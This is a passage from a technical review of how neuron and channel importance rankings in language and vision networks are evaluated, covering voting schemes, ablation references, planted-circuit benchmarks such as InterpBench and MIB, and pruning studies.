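When they instead shifted neurons towards another label's average, Probeless usually did best in M-BERT, though this test suits the way Probeless chooses neurons. In a second multilingual model, XLM-R, the linear ranking was about as good overall. For English tense in layer 7, shifting the linear ranking's neurons produced the right word in the wrong tense 34% of the time, compared with 9% for Probeless. Setting neurons to zero didn't distinguish between the rankings, and sometimes the reversed ranking did better than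 the normal one.

A reference can also be so close to one measure's definition that the others have little chance. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, score pairs of VGG-16 channels from two different layers. Their method traces the class score backwards through the network and calculates how much of it passes through both channels. The reference is the pair's interaction, which takes three removals to measure:

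interaction = intact score − score without a − score without b + score without both

Their measure had a Pearson correlation of 0.528 with this reference. The fall in the score when both channels were removed, which many researchers would regard as the most direct measure of importance, had a correlation of only 0.043. The two simplest alternatives, based on activations and on each channel's separate relevance, each had a correlation of 0.0005.

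A method can have a low value here and still be good at finding important channels, because the reference measures how much two channels depend on each other. For example, if the intact score is 10 and channels a and b each contribute 5 independently, removing both lowers the score to 0. The pair matters a great deal, but its interaction is 10 − 5 − 5 + 0 = 0. A method that adds up the channels' separate effects therefore measures something different from the reference. When Xiong and colleagues grouped positions in the activation maps into eight clusters per layer, the gap nearly closed, with 0.399 for their measure and 0.344 for removal.

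### Letting the measures vote

In 2023, Fan and colleagues noted that research on language models had neither a standard metric for comparing neuron rankings nor a benchmark. They thought it impractical to annotate neurons with correct answers, so they proposed a voting scheme across methods, based on the hypothesis that neurons selected by many different methods carry more information than others.

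They proposed two scores. If S₁ and S₂ are the sets of top neurons chosen by two methods, their overlap is the IoU:

o(1, 2) = number of neurons in both S₁ and S₂ / number in either

AvgOverlap is the average of this overlap between one method and each of the others:

AvgOverlap(i) = sum of o(i, j) over the other methods j / number of other methods

NeuronVote also takes the order of the neurons into account. Every method gives points to the neurons on its list of length s, with the most points for first place, and the points form a combined ranking:

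points(n) = Σ [s − position of neuron n in method m's list], summed over the methods m

NeuronVote(i) = o(method i's list, the s neurons with the most points)

The published formula sorts the points in ascending order, which would put the least popular neurons first. This looks like a slip, since the text says neurons near the top of many lists should get more weight. When Fan and colleagues score a method, they leave out its own vote.

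For example, suppose the tested method picks neurons 7, 2 and 5, and the other two methods pick 7, 5 and 9 and 2, 7 and 4. The tested list shares two neurons with each of the other lists, out of four distinct neurons in each pair of lists, so its AvgOverlap is 0.5. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, the other methods give neuron 7 five points, neuron 2 three, neuron 5 two, and neurons 9 and 4 one each. The top three are 7, 2 and 5, the same as the tested list, so its NeuronVote is 1. NeuronVote tends to be higher than AvgOverlap because combining the votes removes the choices that only one method makes.

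Fan and colleagues compared six methods on three models (BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R), using parts of speech, types of meaning and types of phrase as the concepts. The results below are for BERT and parts of speech, averaged over lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons from layers 1, 6 and 12.

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic-net probe | 0.258 | 0.514 |
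| Lasso probe | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge probe | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU with the concept | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian probe | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random neurons | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The random score is almost exactly the 0.020 expected by chance for lists of these lengths. The ridge probe, which had done best on the classifier test, came fourth on one score and fifth on the other. Fan and colleagues describe Probeless as the most compatible method in every layer and model. But in their table for parts of speech, Probeless had the highest NeuronVote in eight of the nine cases, and the elastic-net probe narrowly beat it in the first layer of BERT.

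They also report that ranking methods share over 60% of their top neurons, but this holds only for the pairs that overlap most. Probeless and the elastic-net probe overlapped by 66%, and the elastic-net and lasso probes by up to 64%. The ridge probe overlapped with other methods by at most 29%. It isn't clear whether these percentages are shares of the list or IoU values. For lists of 50, a share of 66% would mean 33 neurons in common, while an IoU of 66% would mean about 40. The overlap for random neurons was below 3%, which suggests the percentages are IoU values, because random lists of these lengths would share about 4% of their members.

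Agreement among methods doesn't show that they are correct. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of very similar methods could form a "lobby" and outvote the rest. The lasso and elastic-net probes are an obvious candidate, since they differ only in one penalty term, and a method that agrees with one will usually get credit for agreeing with the other. Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that a new method that finds an entirely different set of neurons would get a low score. They consider this more theoretical than practical, and suggest including many different methods to guard against it.

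This possibility seems more likely to matter in practice if ablation is one of the methods being compared. All six voting methods identify neurons that carry information about a concept, and none measures the effect of removing a neuron. In the toy network from the earlier sections, correlational methods would agree on units A, B and D and rank C last. Single-unit zeroing ranks C first, so it would get a low score for disagreeing, while the unconnected unit D would receive as many votes as A.

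Fan and colleagues left out ablation because they wanted to compare methods that take a concept as input and return neurons for it. They excluded methods that start from the model's output, though they accepted that these are effective at finding neurons that play a role in predictions. The comparison is coherent within that scope. A high score shows that a method agrees with others about where information is, but it is little evidence of which neurons the model uses.

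The Gaussian probe's low score is also hard to interpret, and Fan and colleagues take it as a reason for further investigation. Whether the method is good depends on what the ranking is for. In Antverg and Belinkov's classifier tests, it gave the best ranking for small sets of neurons, but it was usually the worst of the three methods when they shifted neurons.

### Why there is no answer key

A benchmark with correct answers would need a list of the units that matter, and there may be several equally good lists. The toy network classifies every image correctly with only A and C, or with only B and C. An answer key listing A and C would mark a method wrong for choosing B and C. Two methods could therefore both be right while agreeing on only one of their two units.

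Units also contribute to several classes or concepts at once, so the ground truth would need an importance value for every pair of unit and class. People can't determine these values by looking at images that activate a unit, because the images show only what the unit responds to, not how important it is for each class.

The most serious obstacle is that "important" refers to several quantities, which can be completely different even in tiny systems. Gutknecht and colleagues illustrate this with three units, each either on or off. They calculate the average number of units that can each supply the label information alone, and how many units are essential to that information.

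| How the units relate to the label | Units that can supply the information alone | Units it can't do without |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit is a copy of the label | 3 | 0 |
| The label is "yes" if an odd number of units are on | 0 | 3 |
| The first unit is a copy of the label, and the others are unrelated to it | 1 | 1 |

When the units are copies, a probe trained on any one of them is always right, but no unit is essential. Under the odd-number rule, losing any unit destroys the information, yet a probe trained on one unit can't do better than guessing. The two counts agree when a single unit carries everything. They also agree, at zero, in systems where any two of the three units are enough and one alone is useless. Testing or removing single units in such a system would find nothing, although the three units together hold all the information.

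Real networks show a similar separation. Safaai and colleagues calculated two quantities for each channel in three networks: how strongly it responds to variation in its input, and how much information it carries about the correct class's margin over the others, which they estimated from the correlation between activation and margin. Within a layer, the Spearman correlation between the two quantities averaged only 0.012, so no ranking can agree closely with both.

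The separation develops during training and isn't built into the formulas. Before training, when the weights were random, the same correlation was about 0.7 in ResNet-18 and VGG-16. In VGG-16 it had fallen to 0.05 after ten passes through the training images. So a measure validated on one of these quantities in an untrained or barely trained network could seem to predict the other well, but fail to do so once the network is fully trained.

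### Networks with planted mechanisms

When nobody knows which parts of a trained network matter, one solution is to build a network in which those parts are known in advance. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers with planted circuits. Most began as short programs that a tool called Tracr can translate directly into a transformer's weights. The resulting networks have mostly zero weights and activations, which makes them very unlike ordinary trained networks, so Gupta and colleagues trained new networks to carry out the same steps.

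The researchers trained each new network to meet three requirements. It had to give the right answer. When they replaced the activation of a planted part with its value from another input, the output had to change as it would in the program. When they did the same to a part outside the circuit, the output had to stay the same. They added the third requirement to an earlier method, which allowed parts outside the circuit to affect the answer. They trained the 16 main networks until these swaps gave the expected result every time on validation data.

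The benchmark can distinguish methods that were hard to tell apart on natural networks. Gupta and colleagues used it to compare two automatic ways of finding circuits, ACDC and a version of subnetwork probing, and found a clear advantage for ACDC (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison was much less conclusive.

A benchmark of networks with planted circuits doesn't carry over easily to channels. The planted parts are attention heads and MLP blocks, and each is either in the circuit or outside it, so the benchmark provides no order of importance to compare a ranking with. The networks are also language-style transformers that perform simple tasks, and those built from programs have at most four heads per layer. A convolutional network with a planted circuit might use hundreds of channels per layer and distribute its computation among them in ways that its designers didn't plan.

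Even a planted answer depends on the choice of substitute. Gupta and colleagues point out that parts outside the circuit can still contribute a constant, because replacing a constant with itself changes nothing. Unit C in the toy network would count as outside the circuit by this rule. A method that sets units to zero would rank C first, and the benchmark would count that ranking as an error, although removing C does make the network fail.

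### Benchmarks that score the effect of keeping or removing units

The best-known attempt at a shared standard is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025, *MIB*), which covers four tasks and five language models and does not use planted answers. One track compares methods for finding the components and connections most important to a task. Methods that estimate effects from gradients and methods that learn which parts to switch off did best. The other track compares methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable. On that track, features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons.

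*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark, which has a public leaderboard. Entrants to the first track submit either circuits of several sizes or an importance score for every component. The organisers measure how well each circuit reproduces the model's behaviour and take the area under the curve across circuit sizes. This curve resembles those that Melander and colleagues draw when they keep only the top channels. Combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components whose contribution was unstable, which one would expect if noise in the scores is a large part of the problem.

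The benchmark shows that a standard is possible once people agree on models, tasks and a way of removing parts. However, it covers no vision models. Methods also score well for finding a set of parts that is sufficient for a task, so listing one of two interchangeable units can score as well as listing both. Listing both is better for a reader who wants to know every unit that carries the information.

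Another option is to test how well a method predicts the effects of ablations not used to fit it, as Shah and colleagues did with new random removals. This doesn't require knowing the correct importance scores, and anyone can repeat it on a public network. But the result depends on how many units are removed and what replaces them. A method could also do well by predicting the total effect of removing large random groups, without ranking the few most important units correctly.

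Pruning experiments provide plenty of data, but they measure the performance of the network that remains after pruning. Safaai and colleagues compared two groups of scores, one based on how replaceable a channel is within its layer and the other on how much information it carries about the task. They used the same pruning rule for every score and calculated the area under the accuracy curve at matched amounts of computation. The best replaceability score beat the best task-information score by 8.0 percentage points on ResNet-18, 6.6 on VGG-16 and 10.1 on MobileNetV2.

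The same approach beat the best of the other pruning scores tested by 32.4 points on ResNet-18 and 14.4 on MobileNetV2, but it lost to plain weight size by 9.7 on VGG-16. A leaderboard based on VGG-16 would therefore have a different winner from one based on ResNet-18. Safaai and colleagues say that the ranking of the scores also depends on how much retraining is allowed, how the scores are scaled, and how the cuts are divided among layers. A score might win because it removes channels from the right layers, even if it ranks the channels within each layer poorly.

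Their test on single channels tests the ranking more directly. They removed 2,720 channels one at a time without retraining, and compared the increase in loss with several scores. A score based only on how weakly a channel responds to input had a correlation of 0.125 with how harmless its removal was. Adding a term for how well a small group of other channels could reproduce the channel's output raised this to 0.171. When they compared pairs of channels with similar response to input, the better score picked the less harmful removal 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The improvement is real but small, and much less impressive than the pruning results. Without a reliability figure for the measured damage, it is hard to know how much of the remaining disagreement is noise.

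### What recent studies compare

*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) notes that the search for circuits in vision models has mostly focused on neurons, channels and features, while work on language models has moved on to the connections between components. The paper introduces a method for finding such connections in vision transformers.

*FlyHack* (2026) comes closer to a benchmark with a complete reference. It mainly studies a model of the fruit fly's visual system, which is constrained by known connections between 64 cell types and has 734 free parameters trained to estimate motion. The model has few enough components that researchers can intervene on every one. The study scores circuit-finding methods against the effects of these interventions, then checks whether the results change with the type of intervention or the trained copy of the model. This is the right design for the problem,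 but a motion model with 64 cell types is very different from a classifier with thousands of channels.

Other studies judge a selection of channels by its practical usefulness. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) selects channels whose average activations are large and differ from one another, then evaluates the selection by compressing networks, corrupting images and transferring to other tasks. Such results can show that a set of channels is useful without showing which channel matters most to the original network.

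*NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) ranks neurons in the language model GPT-2 large by their importance for a concept such as hate speech. It averages the model's internal state over 2,000 example sentences, feeds this average back into the model, then switches off each neuron in turn and measures how much the probabilities of related words change. To test the ranking for hate speech, the paper switches off the top ten neurons and measures how well the model predicts the last word of ten hateful sentences. This test favours *NEAT* over correlational methods because the ranking is also based on switching neurons off. The test also uses very few sentences and cannot distinguish neurons specific to hate speech from neurons the model needs for all text.

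The table compares six recent set-ups.

| Study | Network | Reference | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safaai and colleagues | ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100 | Increase in loss when one channel is removed; accuracy after pruning | Rank correlation; area under the accuracy curve |
| Melander and colleagues | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Accuracy on a target class and another class as top channels are removed or kept | Area between the two curves |
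| Xiong and colleagues | VGG-16 on ImageNet | Interaction between two channels | Pearson correlation |
| Shu | Four convolutional classifiers | Results after compression, corruption and transfer | No ranking to agree with |
| Gutknecht and colleagues | Ten small networks on handwritten digits | Accuracy lost when one neuron is set to zero | Spearman correlation |
| Kavuri and colleagues | GPT-2 large | Prediction of the last word without the top ten neurons | Rank and probability of the right word |

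No two rows have the same network, reference and agreement score, so none of the results can be compared directly. Even the two studies of VGG-16 used different networks. One network was trained with batch normalization on 100 classes of tiny images, and the other was trained on 1,000 classes of full-sized photographs. Gutknecht and colleagues report a correlation of 0.72, and Safaai and colleagues report 0.171. This is not evidence that the score from Gutknecht and colleagues would do better on ResNet-18, because a layer of five neurons is a much easier case than a layer of several hundred channels with many substitutes.

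Lack of computing power is not the main reason there are so few benchmarks for vision channels. Researchers could ablate every unit of conv5_3 once and publish a table of the drops in class accuracy. But that table would favour measures that resemble setting one unit to zero. A fair benchmark would also need results for other replacement values and for groups of units, and enough images per class to give consistent results across different samples of images.
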